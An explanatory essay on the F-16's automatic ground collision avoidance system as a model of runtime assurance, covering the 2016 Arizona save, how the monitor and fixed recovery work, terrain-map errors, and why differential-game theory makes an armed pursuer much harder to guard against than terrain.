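# Automatic ground collision avoidance as a model for runtime assurance, and its limits against an armed enemy

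## How Auto GCAS takes control, and what runtime assurance means

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software in the F-16 fighter that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it over nearly three decades, and it entered service in 2014. Engineers use it as a standard working example of runtime assurance, a design in which a trusted mechanism monitors a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when safety requires. The best public record of Auto GCAS in operation is a cockpit video from May 2016.

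### The save over Arizona

Two F-16s from an Arizona Air National Guard training squadron flew at each other head-on to begin a practice dogfight. Major Luke O'Sullivan, an instructor, flew one, and a student from an allied air force flew the other. It was the student's first exercise of this kind, according to *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Kamlet, 2016). *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the Air Force's account by Thuloweit, dates the flight to 5 May, while *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American private pilots' association AOPA, dates it to 6 May.

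As the jets passed, the student banked, pulled hard and fell unconscious. In a tight turn the g-force drains blood from the brain, and pilots usually get some warning as their vision narrows. This student said afterwards that he got none. Sources differ on how hard he pulled. Kamlet reports more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. The description that Aviation Week issued with the declassified video, reprinted in The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*, gives around 8.3 g. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives 8.4 g, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly 9 g. Rounding probably explains most of the spread, and the exact figure doesn't affect the account of the recovery.

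The throttle stayed at full afterburner, where the student had set it. From a little over 17,000 feet, the jet rolled to about 135 degrees of bank, well past vertical, and its nose dropped to about 50 degrees below the horizon (55 in The Aviationist and AOPA). It reached Mach 1.12 on the way down.

O'Sullivan made the first radio call, "two, recover", as the student's jet passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. Just above 11,000 feet a recorded voice in the cockpit warned "altitude, altitude", and O'Sullivan called again. The third call came at about 9,000 feet. At almost the same moment, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS took the controls, rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull. Hobbs and colleagues put the cockpit's last spoken warning, "pull up", at around 8,000 feet, which would mean the recovery had already begun when it sounded.

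The student regained consciousness during the maneuver, pulled back hard on the stick and cut the throttle to idle. The jet bottomed out at about 4,370 feet. Its radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, read as low as 2,940 feet. The whole episode took just under 30 seconds. O'Sullivan had lost sight of the other aircraft and did not know what had saved it. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that the two pilots worked it out from the tape after landing.

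Almost 3,000 feet is a large margin for a system that is supposed to act at the last moment. According to Kamlet, the software assumed that the afterburner would stay lit and the pilot would stay unconscious, and calculated that such a recovery needed more height. Both assumptions failed when the student woke up. Because he pulled harder than the system alone, the lowest altitude is a poor measure of what the automatic recovery would have done without him, but he did not affect when the system took over.

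### Why a warning was not enough

The accident that nearly happened over Arizona would have been a controlled flight into terrain, a common type of crash in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground or water. Causes include loss of consciousness and spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose track of which way is up.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), by engineers at Lockheed Martin and AFRL, attributes 25 percent of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years to controlled flight into terrain, and ranks it as the leading cause of death in those aircraft. The usual figures for the F-16 are 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* credits both to Air Force statistics, but doesn't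 say which years they cover or make clear whether the 26 percent refers to F-16s alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the 75 percent figure in late 2015 or early 2016, beside an interview with Amy Burns, who managed the program at AFRL. The system had then been in service for little more than a year, so the figure mainly describes the fleet before Auto GCAS. It also reaches the public through people with an interest in promoting the system, although the rough agreement between the 25 and 26 percent figures for aircraft losses is somewhat reassuring.

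Burns told the magazine that engineers had already put six different manual warning systems on the F-16, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Griffin and colleagues explain that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often goes off when the pilot has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. Those who most need the warning may be too busy or disoriented to take it in, or may be unconscious, as the Arizona student was. More training did not help, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted who would crash. An automatic recovery does not have to leave the pilot time to react, so it can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

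### The algorithm, step by step

The software first uses satellite and inertial navigation to work out the aircraft's position and motion. It then places the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights, which the pilot loads before takeoff. A first version in the mid-1980s relied on the radar altimeter, which points straight down and so missed any hillside ahead. In 1992 the developers replaced the altimeter with the stored map, and since then Auto GCAS has used the map instead of sensing the ground.

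The software then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, rather than extending its present path to see whether it hits the ground. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 slide deck by NASA's project manager, Skoog, divides the predicted path into a short delay, the recovery maneuver (a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up) and a climb. The calculation accounts for the aircraft's mass, what it is carrying and the thrust available. As The Aviationist points out, Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so the calculation has to use the current setting, which is why the pull-up over Arizona came early.

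This choice of what to predict makes the system acceptable to fighter pilots. A pilot diving at a target on a strafing run is on a collision course with the ground for many seconds, but Auto GCAS does not intervene as long as a recovery started immediately would still clear the terrain.

Meanwhile another routine simplifies the map so that a flight computer can check it quickly. It selects a patch of terrain in front of the aircraft, usually fan-shaped. In a turn, the fan angles into the turn. In a steep dive, the patch becomes an octagon because the aircraft might pull out in any direction. The routine divides the patch into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a two-dimensional profile of the terrain. This is cautious, because a peak off to one side counts as though it stood directly in the way.

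The software then compares the predicted recovery path with the skyline, adding a safety buffer. If the two touch at any point, it requests a "fly-up". Engineers measure the margin as "time available", the number of seconds a recovery could be delayed and still just clear the ground. They set the trigger to come later than an alert pilot would have acted, which in tests meant with less than 1.5 seconds left.

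When the request arrives, a part of the flight control software called the coupler flies the roll and the pull. By then the pilot has seen converging chevrons on the display and heard a warning. The coupler can cancel the pilot's inputs, but the student over Arizona added to the pull, and Fabara notes in an Air Force graphic, *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, that the pilot can end the recovery at any time. Kamlet's statement that the system locks the pilot's controls is therefore too strong. Unless the pilot ends it, the recovery continues until the software finds that the aircraft will clear the terrain, and control then returns to the pilot. At that point the jet is climbing away from the ground, a condition in which it can remain safe indefinitely.

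### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Hobbs, of AFRL, and colleagues use Auto GCAS as the running example in a tutorial on runtime assurance. Runtime assurance splits a control system into two parts. One is designed for performance and can be arbitrarily complex. The other only enforces safety, passing the first part's commands through unchanged when they are safe and altering them when they are not.

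Some runtime assurance designs change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Auto GCAS uses an older, blunter approach, the Simplex architecture, which switches from one controller to another. It has four parts.

The *primary controller* normally runs the machine and does not have to be verified. In the F-16 this is the pilot, and no test or proof could have established that the student would stay awake at 8 g. The *monitor* predicts whether the machine is about to break a safety limit. In Auto GCAS it consists of the trajectory prediction, the terrain scan and the comparison between them. The *backup controller* is simple and ready to take over at any moment. In Auto GCAS it flies a single fixed recovery, the roll and the 5 g pull. The *switch* determines whose commands reach the control surfaces. The Auto GCAS switch latches, meaning that once it has gone over to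 the backup, it stays there until the aircraft is on a path clear of terrain, even if the alarm condition lapses sooner.

The arrangement is attractive because the argument for its safety doesn't depend on the primary controller. If the monitor and the backup work, it makes no difference whether the commands they override come from a sleeping student, a distracted veteran or a neural network, and engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. That is why people who build autonomous aircraft are so interested in a device for rescuing human pilots. But Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as an addition to some confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it, and they list its drawbacks, including more components that can fail and a larger surface for cyberattack.

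Using one fixed maneuver gives up some performance, since a computer could often find a better escape for the particular hill. But engineers can verify the maneuver in advance, and pilots recognize it as what they would have done themselves. Hobbs and colleagues say this recognition greatly improved its reputation among pilots.

In the F-16, unlike in the textbook diagram, the primary controller can also override the backup, by interrupting the recovery or turning the system off. The F-16 also differs from the diagram in which parts have to be trustworthy. Only the coupler has to run on redundant, flight-critical hardware. Designers may put the prediction and the map in ordinary avionics, so the developers added integrity monitors that check the health of the whole chain before they allow a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed inertial navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to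 roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

That case explains an ordering that looks backwards at first. Griffin and colleagues state three top-level requirements, from which the developers derived all the others:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
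3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When requirements conflict, the higher one takes priority. If an attempt to prevent a collision might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system goes inactive. Avoiding collisions therefore ranks last, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. According to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), research on ground collision avoidance has yet to deal adequately with the requirement not to obstruct the mission.

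In practice, much of the ordering takes the form of conditions under which Auto GCAS will not act. It stays inactive during landing, when the pilot is descending to the ground on purpose, and during aerial refuelling, when a sudden roll and pull beside a tanker could cause a collision. It will not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly (it warns the pilot of this) or when the angle of attack is too high, since the maneuver could then end in loss of control. It also will not act while any subsystem it depends on has failed, but it becomes available again once the failure clears. Pilots can also switch the system off or choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the safety buffers for low-level flying and gives less protection.

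Accepting these gaps in protection is sensible against terrain, because they are short and only coincide with danger by chance. An enemy who knew when they occur could wait for one, such as the moment the fuel hose connects. Most of the steps above also rely on the threat being terrain: the map loaded before takeoff is still correct an hour later, a ridge below the predicted path will not rise into it, and one maneuver is enough because up is always away from the ground. None of this holds for a missile or a hostile pilot. Would the success of Auto GCAS against the ground be evidence of anything about a fallback built on the same plan to protect an aircraft from an armed opponent?

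## Why safety can be checked against terrain

Whether the success of Auto GCAS carries over to other hazards depends on what its monitor establishes each time it leaves the pilot in control. The monitor has to establish that a recovery would still work, not just that the aircraft hasn't hit anything yet. If the recovery over Arizona had started a few seconds later, it would have failed, even though the jet would still have been undamaged and in clear air when it began. The theory of runtime assurance starts from this distinction between not having crashed and being safe, which Hobbs and colleagues illustrate with a car driving at a wall.

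### A car and a wall

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The car's state is everything needed to predict its motion, which here means its distance from the wall and its speed. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of all states that currently break no limit the *constraint set*. The car is in this set but not in the *safe set*, which contains only those states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely.

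For the car, the boundary of the safe set takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the brakes can take off at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. A car moving at speed v then needs v units of time to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/2. It is safe if that is no more than its distance d from the wall, or

v² ≤ 2d

Take two cars, each 8 units from the wall, so that 2d is 16. The first has a speed of 3. Its speed squared is 9, and it needs 4.5 units of road to stop, which leaves 3.5 to spare. The second has a speed of 5. Its speed squared is 25, and it needs 12.5 units of road, more than the 8 it has. Even if it brakes at full force from the start, it hits the wall 2 units of time later, still moving at a speed of 3. An alarm set to a fixed distance from the wall would go off at the same point for both cars, too early for slow cars and too late for fast ones.

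The safe set also depends on the brakes. If they were half as strong, the slower car would need 9 units of road to stop instead of 4.5, so from the same place and speed it too would be unable to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is defined only for a vehicle together with its controller.

The safe set is useful because it is *forward invariant*. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside the set stays inside it for as long as that controller is in charge. Under full braking, 2d − v² stays constant because 2d and v² fall at the same rate. The slower car begins with a margin of 16 − 9 = 7 and stops with a margin of 7 − 0 = 7. A car that is safe when it starts to brake therefore stays safe. The constraint set is not forward invariant, because the faster car starts inside it and leaves it by hitting the wall.

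### Testing one state at a time

Nobody has a simple formula for the boundary of the safe set for an F-16 flying over mountains. In principle, engineers could compute it in advance by checking every state, but there are too many. Even a simplified aircraft model has six variables: three for position and one each for speed, climb angle and heading. With a hundred values for each, there are a trillion combinations. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who flew a safety system on a modified F-16, call this problem by its standard name, the curse of dimensionality.

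The way round it is to leave the boundary undrawn and test only the state the aircraft is in now. Software simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over, and checks two things about the simulated path. In symbols, the safe set is

S = { x : φ(t, x) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B }

Here x is a state of the aircraft, and ∈ means "belongs to". C is the constraint set, which for Auto GCAS is every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. φ(t, x) is the state the aircraft would reach after t seconds if the backup controller took over at x, and T is the length of the simulation in seconds. B is the set of terminal safe conditions, in which the aircraft can remain safe indefinitely under the backup controller. The formula therefore puts x in the safe set S if the simulated recovery stays above the ground throughout and ends in a state in B. Control engineers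 call the test implicit because it shows whether a given state is safe without describing the whole safe set.

For the car, B consists of being on the near side of the wall and not moving towards it. The simulation then looks like this:

| Time since braking began | Slower car: distance left | Slower car: speed | Faster car: distance left | Faster car: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
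| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 (impact) | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0 | – | – |

The slower car meets both conditions at time 3. The table also shows that the condition on the end of the path matters, because a test that checked only for violations would have passed the faster car if the simulation had stopped at time 1, when that car was 3.5 units from the wall and had broken no limit.

The end condition means that a few seconds of simulation can support a claim about all later time. Singletary and colleagues explain that the backup controller can hold the vehicle inside B once it gets there, so nothing after T needs simulating. They also reduce the test to a single number, the smallest margin anywhere along the path or at its end. The state passes if that number is not negative.

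A monitor protects the vehicle by applying this test one step ahead. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the software predicts where the primary controller's next command would put the vehicle and runs the simulation from there. If the simulation passes, the command goes through. If it fails, the backup controller takes over from the current state, which passed the same test a moment earlier. The vehicle therefore enters only states from which the software has already checked an escape, however bad the primary controller's commands are.

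An aircraft can't stop, so the end condition is harder for it to meet than for a car. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe place as one such condition for aeroplanes. Auto GCAS uses a climb away from the ground. This is a looser condition than being parked, since a jet with its throttle at idle can't climb forever and there may be a higher mountain further on. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a weaker form of the test, in which the end state is safe, and the guarantee holds, only for a limited time. The F-16's climb is arguably somewhere between a permanently safe state and a temporarily safe one. In practice, this matters little so long as the system is still running and can recover the aircraft again.

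### What each property of terrain contributes

The formula contains few ingredients, and terrain is unusually kind to each of them.

The ground doesn't move during the few seconds the software simulates, so C is the same at the end of the simulation as at the start. The software therefore has to forecast only the aircraft's own motion, and it can check the future path against a map of the present terrain. The argument for forward invariance also depends on C staying the same. After the backup controller has flown the first second of a recovery, the software's earlier check of the remaining path is still valid. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller may even fail to find a new escape at some moment, provided the vehicle can follow the last one it found. If the hazard could accelerate, a path that was clear a second ago might not be clear now.

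A map supplies C in places the aircraft cannot sense. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016), a thesis on adapting Auto GCAS to large aircraft, compares stored maps with radar altimeters and with radars that scan the terrain ahead. The radars have a limited view of terrain far ahead and a very limited view to either side. A recovery that turns or takes a long time passes over ground that they may not have measured when the software has to decide. A stored map covers all of that ground equally well. It also emits no signal for an enemy to detect, which is an advantage for a combat aircraft.

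We can believe φ because the forces on an aircraft over the next ten seconds follow from its speed, weight, thrust and control settings, and engineers have measured how those relate. A simple model is enough for the prediction. Trombetta treats the aircraft as a single point with a speed, a climb angle and a heading, and cites NASA engineers who built a ground avoidance system for a small drone and found that they did not need to fully simulate its rotation. The simpler model was enough because they allowed a margin around the predicted path.

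Finally, φ depends on which backup controller the software simulates. For terrain, that controller can be the single, pre-verified roll and pull-up, and a flight computer can simulate that one path many times a second. In 2016 Trombetta judged that calculating the best possible escape was too slow to do in flight, and used such calculations as a benchmark for simpler methods. Faster computers weaken that objection.

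The test needs both C and φ to be right at every point along the path, so one of these properties cannot make up for the lack of another, and a hazard that lacks only one of the four can be much harder to check. A perfect map of where something was a minute ago is of little use if the thing can move. Good physics is of limited help if the motion depends on somebody's decision.

### The ground does not respond

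There is a further advantage that doesn't appear in the formula. The ground does nothing about the monitor.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act, and against terrain the software can calculate how fast waiting uses up margin. The slower car in the example could keep its speed of 3 until it was 4.5 units from the wall and still stop in time by braking fully. If the wall could exploit the delay, the last moment for effective braking might pass without warning, and waiting for it would become a weakness.

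Being predictable also adds no risk, because terrain does not change in response to what the aircraft does. The F-16's recovery maneuver is public knowledge, as is roughly when the system flies it. An aircraft could dive at the same ridge a hundred times and pull up the same way each time, and the hundredth recovery would be no riskier than the first. A successful test against a mountain also remains good evidence years later, provided the aircraft and the software have not changed much. Engineers can therefore treat a record of trials as a sample of what will happen in service. Much of the confidence in Auto GCAS probably rests on this property of terrain, which is easy to overlook because nobody had to design it.

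### Where real terrain falls short

So far the account has assumed a perfect map and a perfect prediction, but real systems have neither. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) examined how to bring the system to light aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They traced nearly all the major or hazardous deficiencies first found in the military versions to inaccurate, corrupted or missing map data. Their team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on Auto GCAS for the F-16 and F-35. If they are right, the serious failures lay mostly in C, which seems as if it should be the easiest ingredient.

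The older military terrain maps combined surveys made decades apart. Trombetta cites vertical errors of hundreds of feet in them, and in some places over a thousand. A safety margin big enough to cover a thousand-foot error would make low flying impossible, so a better map was necessary. The one Trombetta used came from a radar survey by the Space Shuttle Endeavour in February 2000, with a vertical accuracy of about 9 meters, or 30 feet. The largest errors were over steep ground, where accuracy matters most for avoiding a collision.

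Such a map is a grid of heights, 90 meters apart in one common version and 30 in a finer one. It leaves out the ground between grid points, where a sharp crest may rise higher than any of the points around it. Simplifying the map with software may add more errors. The NASA drone carried its map on a mobile phone, so the engineers compressed terrain data for the whole world from 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes by replacing stretches of similar ground with sloping tiles. They limited the error this could introduce, so they knew how much to allow for.

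The shuttle's radar recorded the first thing that reflected its signal, so over dense forest the map shows a height close to the treetops. Trombetta regards this error as acceptable because it makes the ground appear too high and the aircraft recovers early. Towers are a worse problem because a thin mast can stand between grid points, and a survey from 2000 can't include one built in 2010. Designers can add a separate obstacle database, but LeClair and colleagues would leave it optional for light aircraft because obstacles are so likely to set off unwanted recoveries. The test therefore checks safety only against the ground as mapped, and the pilot still has to look out for masts.

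The simulated path also has gaps. A computer calculates the aircraft's position at separate instants, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that checking those instants does not strictly prove that the path between them is clear. At 652 knots, the speed at which the system took over above Arizona, an aircraft covers about 170 meters in half a second, so a simulation with one point every half second could miss a narrow ridge. Designers can use more points, or calculate how far the aircraft could stray between them and add that distance to the margin. Hobbs and colleagues consider the sampled test good enough for most practical purposes.

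Prediction errors grow as the software looks further ahead. Wind is one source of error, and the NASA team recommended including it in the calculation once it exceeded 15 to 30 percent of the aircraft's speed. For a drone flying at 60 knots, that means a wind of 9 to 18 knots, which is common. For a jet at 450 knots, even the lower threshold is nearly 70 knots. The drone's software also scanned a strip of terrain that widened with distance along the predicted path, to cover all the places the aircraft might be. A fighter needs this less because it can be climbing away within seconds.

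### Aircraft that need more than one way out

Of these properties, the single maneuver depends most on the aircraft. An F-16 has enough thrust to climb over most terrain ahead of it, but a loaded transport may not. In a box canyon, a steep-sided valley with a high wall at the far end, the transport's crew can be in clear air with working controls and already have no room to climb out or turn around.

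If the only backup is a straight climb, the transport's monitor has to act miles before the ridge. It would then often interrupt crews who could safely have turned away, and it would have to predict so far ahead that the errors would become serious. The usual solution is to simulate several escape maneuvers and count a state as safe if at least one passes the test. Each added maneuver can only enlarge the safe set, so the system can wait longer before it acts.

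The NASA drone could escape with a straight climb, a climbing left turn or a climbing right turn. Its software followed what the engineers called a "last man standing" rule. It did not intervene while any of the three paths was clear, and when all of them met terrain, it flew the one that had stayed clear the longest. Trombetta's design for transports, which he later flight-tested, used the same idea with three or five paths. LeClair and colleagues found that having several escape paths also reduces how hard the aircraft must pull, which matters for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g. They still say that low flying among mountains is especially difficult for aircraft limited to such gentle maneuvers.

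This sacrifices some of the simplicity that made the fixed maneuver attractive, because engineers must verify several maneuvers and the computer must simulate several paths. But each path is still a prediction of the aircraft's own motion over stationary ground, so the logic is the same.

### What a buffer can absorb

Designers deal with most of these imperfections by adding a buffer. They replace C in the formula with a smaller set, for instance by treating the ground as 100 feet higher than the map shows, and require the simulated path to stay inside that set. As long as the combined error from the map, the navigation and the prediction is smaller than the buffer, a path that passes this test will also clear the real ground.

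Adding a fixed clearance makes the system intervene earlier, sometimes much earlier. LeClair and colleagues calculated what an existing terrain-warning standard requires for light aircraft in cruise, where it adds 200 feet of clearance to a three-second allowance for the pilot to react. The warning must come with 9 seconds left in a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, and with 51 seconds left in a descent of 250 feet per minute. A pilot may reasonably take a warning that early as a sign that the device is broken. The F-16 system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left. LeClair and colleagues accept 200 feet in cruise and 100 feet near airports as sensible clearances to achieve, but they treat time as the better measure of when to act.

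Some errors are too large for any tolerable buffer to cover, so the system must detect the fault and stand down. Navigation is the clearest case, because an error in the aircraft's own height has the same effect as a terrain map that is wrong everywhere by that amount. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose that the system go into standby before the error in satellite altitude reaches 200 feet.

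Within those limits, buffers work against terrain because engineers can measure the errors beforehand and the errors don't change in response to the aircraft. A survey that is 9 meters off over a hillside is still 9 meters off when a jet relies on it. Engineers can compare the map with the ground, find how large the errors get, add a margin and expect the buffer to still be large enough next year. To size a buffer against an opponent in the same way, they would need a limit on what the opponent can do, and the opponent would have good reason to look for cases where that limit was wrong.

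## What theory says when the hazard chooses its moves

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1950s as a *differential game*, a contest in which two sides steer the same continuously changing situation towards opposite ends. In a *pursuit-evasion game*, a pursuer such as a missile tries to catch an evader such as an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs began the work at the RAND Corporation. The history *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* traces its basic ideas to "Games of pursuit", an internal RAND paper he wrote in November 1951. He examined the formal definition of a differential game in *Differential Games II* (1954).

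Isaacs thought of ordinary control problems as games with one player. In those terms, Auto GCAS handles a one-player game because terrain makes no moves, and protecting the same aircraft from a missile adds a second player. In the introduction to his 1965 book, excerpted in *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* on the mathematics history archive MacTutor, he wrote that the added difficulty "can be enormous" and gave this as one reason game theory had so far done little for warfare.

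### From a maneuver to a strategy

A state is safe against terrain if some maneuver clears the ground. An opponent can see a maneuver begin and respond, so a maneuver chosen in advance may fail. The aircraft instead needs a strategy, a rule that gives an action for every possible situation. The monitor then has to establish that some strategy avoids the hazard whatever the opponent does.

A safe set still exists under this stricter test. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, calls a starting state capturable if the pursuer has a strategy that succeeds against any defence, and safe if the evader has a strategy that escapes any pursuit. Mathematicians have proved that each state is one or the other for essentially every pursuit game of interest. The surface between the two regions is called the *barrier*. On the barrier, each side can stop the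 other from moving the state into the region that favours the other. The state therefore stays on the barrier if both sides play perfectly, but a mistake by either side can move it into the opponent's region.

The modern way to calculate these regions comes from Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They start from the states that count as a collision and work backwards to find every state from which the pursuer can force one. In notation close to that of the terrain test, the unsafe set is

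U = { x : for some γ and every a, φ(t, x, a, γ[a]) ∈ K for some t from 0 to T }

Here K is the set of collision states, and a is the aircraft's control inputs over the next T seconds. γ is an enemy strategy, and γ[a] is the enemy's response to a. The path φ now depends on both sides' actions. A state is unsafe if the enemy has one strategy that causes a collision whatever the aircraft does. Every other state is safe for at least T seconds.

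The result depends on what each side knows when it acts. If both had to commit to a complete plan without seeing the other's, the game would not resemble flying, because pilots and missiles react. If the enemy could read the aircraft's plan for the next ten seconds, it would have unrealistic knowledge of the future. Letting both sides react to the current state is realistic, but Mitchell and colleagues found that version hard to turn into an equation they could solve. They instead assumed that the enemy sees the current state and the aircraft's command at that instant, but nothing later. This slightly favors the enemy, so it can make the unsafe set too large but not too small, which keeps any error on the safe side.

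The safe set shrinks because the enemy has options. A stationary object is in effect a pursuer whose only option is to do nothing, and each added option may add states to the unsafe set U but can't remove any. How much the safe set shrinks depends almost entirely on what the enemy can do.

### An accelerating hazard on a line

The car and the wall need only one change to show this. Suppose an aircraft and a hazard are closing at v = 200 meters per second along a straight line, and the aircraft can accelerate away at 5 g, about 49 meters per second squared. If the hazard accelerates after it, only the difference between the two accelerations reduces the closing speed. The gap stops shrinking after v/(a₁ − a₂) seconds, where a₁ is the aircraft's acceleration and a₂ the pursuer's. By the same arithmetic as for the car, the distance the aircraft needs is

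d = v² / 2(a₁ − a₂)

For a passive hazard this is 40,000 divided by 98, or about 408 meters.

| Pursuer's acceleration | Distance needed | Time until the gap stops shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 408 m | 4.1 s |
| 2.5 g | 816 m | 8.2 s |
| 4 g | 2,039 m | 20.4 s |
| 5 g or more, without limit | No distance is enough | Never |
| 6 g for 5 s, then coasting | 1,755 m | 10.1 s |

The last row takes two steps to calculate. While its motor burns, the pursuer accelerates at 6 g, 1 g more than the aircraft, so the closing speed rises from 200 to 249 meters per second and the gap shrinks by 1,123 meters. The pursuer then coasts, and the aircraft needs another 632 meters to bring the closing speed to zero. The total of 1,755 meters is less than the aircraft needs against a weaker pursuer that never runs out of fuel. For a rocket, how long the motor burns can matter as much as how hard it pushes.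 If the motor in this example burned for six seconds instead of five, the aircraft would need about 305 meters more.

The extra buffer needed to cover an error in the enemy's assumed acceleration depends on what that acceleration is. By contrast, if a map is 30 feet too low, 30 feet of extra clearance makes up for it, wherever the hill is. In this example, underrating the pursuer by 1 g requires about 100 meters of extra buffer if it was assumed to be passive but has 1 g, and about 1,020 meters if it was assumed to have 3 g but has 4. At 5 g no buffer is enough. Uncertainty about the enemy therefore matters most when the two sides are evenly matched.

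These distances are illustrations, not combat ranges. A fighter can pull 5 g in a turn, but no jet can speed up at that rate. In the 4 g case, the aircraft would have to gain 1,000 meters per second in 20 seconds. The model also leaves out drag, gravity, the ground, sensor errors, the reach of the warhead and the possibility of a second missile. In the model, the escape begins instantly, although each second of delay at this closing speed would use up at least 200 meters.

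Turning can help the evader or the pursuer. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* recalls a classical result that, in a simple game where both sides can turn without limit, the pursuer can intercept if and only if it is faster. Limits on turning make the answer much more complicated. The textbook section *Differential Game Theory* describes Isaacs's best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, in which a fast car that can't turn sharply chases a slower pedestrian who can step in any direction. If the car's turning circle is wide enough, the pedestrian can keep stepping aside. An aircraft may be able to dodge a faster missile in the same way, so the result that no distance is enough holds for pursuit along a line but not for pursuit in the air.

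### What an enemy takes away

The theory can handle a hazard that moves. Isaacs found that avoiding collisions between two cooperating aircraft leads to the same mathematics as a pursuit, except that both players try to keep the distance large. A friendly aircraft that moves may even make the problem easier, because it can turn away too. An enemy is harder to handle because it chooses its moves to work against the aircraft.

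The software therefore has to check the recovery against every place the enemy could have reached, and the width of that region grows with the square of the time simulated. A pursuer with 4 g available can be about 490 meters from its expected position after five seconds, and 1,960 meters after ten. Terrain systems can simulate further ahead with a modest loss of accuracy, but against a maneuvering enemy a long simulation may find a possible hit almost everywhere.

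Concealment is harder to deal with, because the calculation starts from a known state. Bernhard defines his games as ones of complete information, in which both players know the state exactly and instantly. Mitchell and colleagues give the enemy extra knowledge, but the aircraft in their version still has to know where the missile is. If the monitor has only a rough idea, it must treat every state consistent with its sensors as possible and approve the situation only if all of them are safe. A launcher that hasn't switched on its radar could be almost anywhere, and some of those positions will usually be unsafe for the aircraft. A monitor that allowed for all of them would hardly ever approve anything, and ignoring undetected launchers would limit its protection to the ones it had found.

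Unlike terrain, an enemy can deceive the system into the opposite error, using decoys or false signals to trigger a recovery that the aircraft doesn't need. A false fly-up is a nuisance for Auto GCAS, but in combat the enemy may be trying to cause one.

The enemy's missile obeys the same physical laws as the aircraft, but its mass, thrust and steering limits are secret. The aircraft's operators learn about them through intelligence from observed tests, captured examples, and inference from the missile's size and shape. This evidence is sometimes very good, but engineers can't reproduce it on demand.

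The single fixed recovery is the property an enemy can most directly exploit. Mitchell and colleagues ruled out an enemy who knows the aircraft's future commands, but a backup controller that commits to one published maneuver comes close to creating one. Anyone who recognizes the start of the roll knows roughly where the jet will be several seconds later. A calculation that assumes the aircraft will use its best strategy therefore overestimates the safe set of an aircraft that will always roll upright and pull 5 g.

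### Random escapes

One remedy is to be unpredictable, which Isaacs studied too. In the 1950s paper *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, he imagined a battleship trying to survive an attack by a bomber that carries a single bomb. The bomb takes time to fall, so the bomber has to aim at where the ship will be. Any fixed plan of evasion would fail once the bomber learned it, so the ship should choose its moves at random, with carefully chosen odds.

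The right odds for the ship's moves are hard to choose. Suppose the ship tries to be equally likely to end up at any point it could reach before the bomb lands. It can reach the most distant points only by sailing straight, so it has to sail straight often. This makes it predictable once it has begun a straight run, and a patient bomber can wait for that moment and bomb the point where the run would end.

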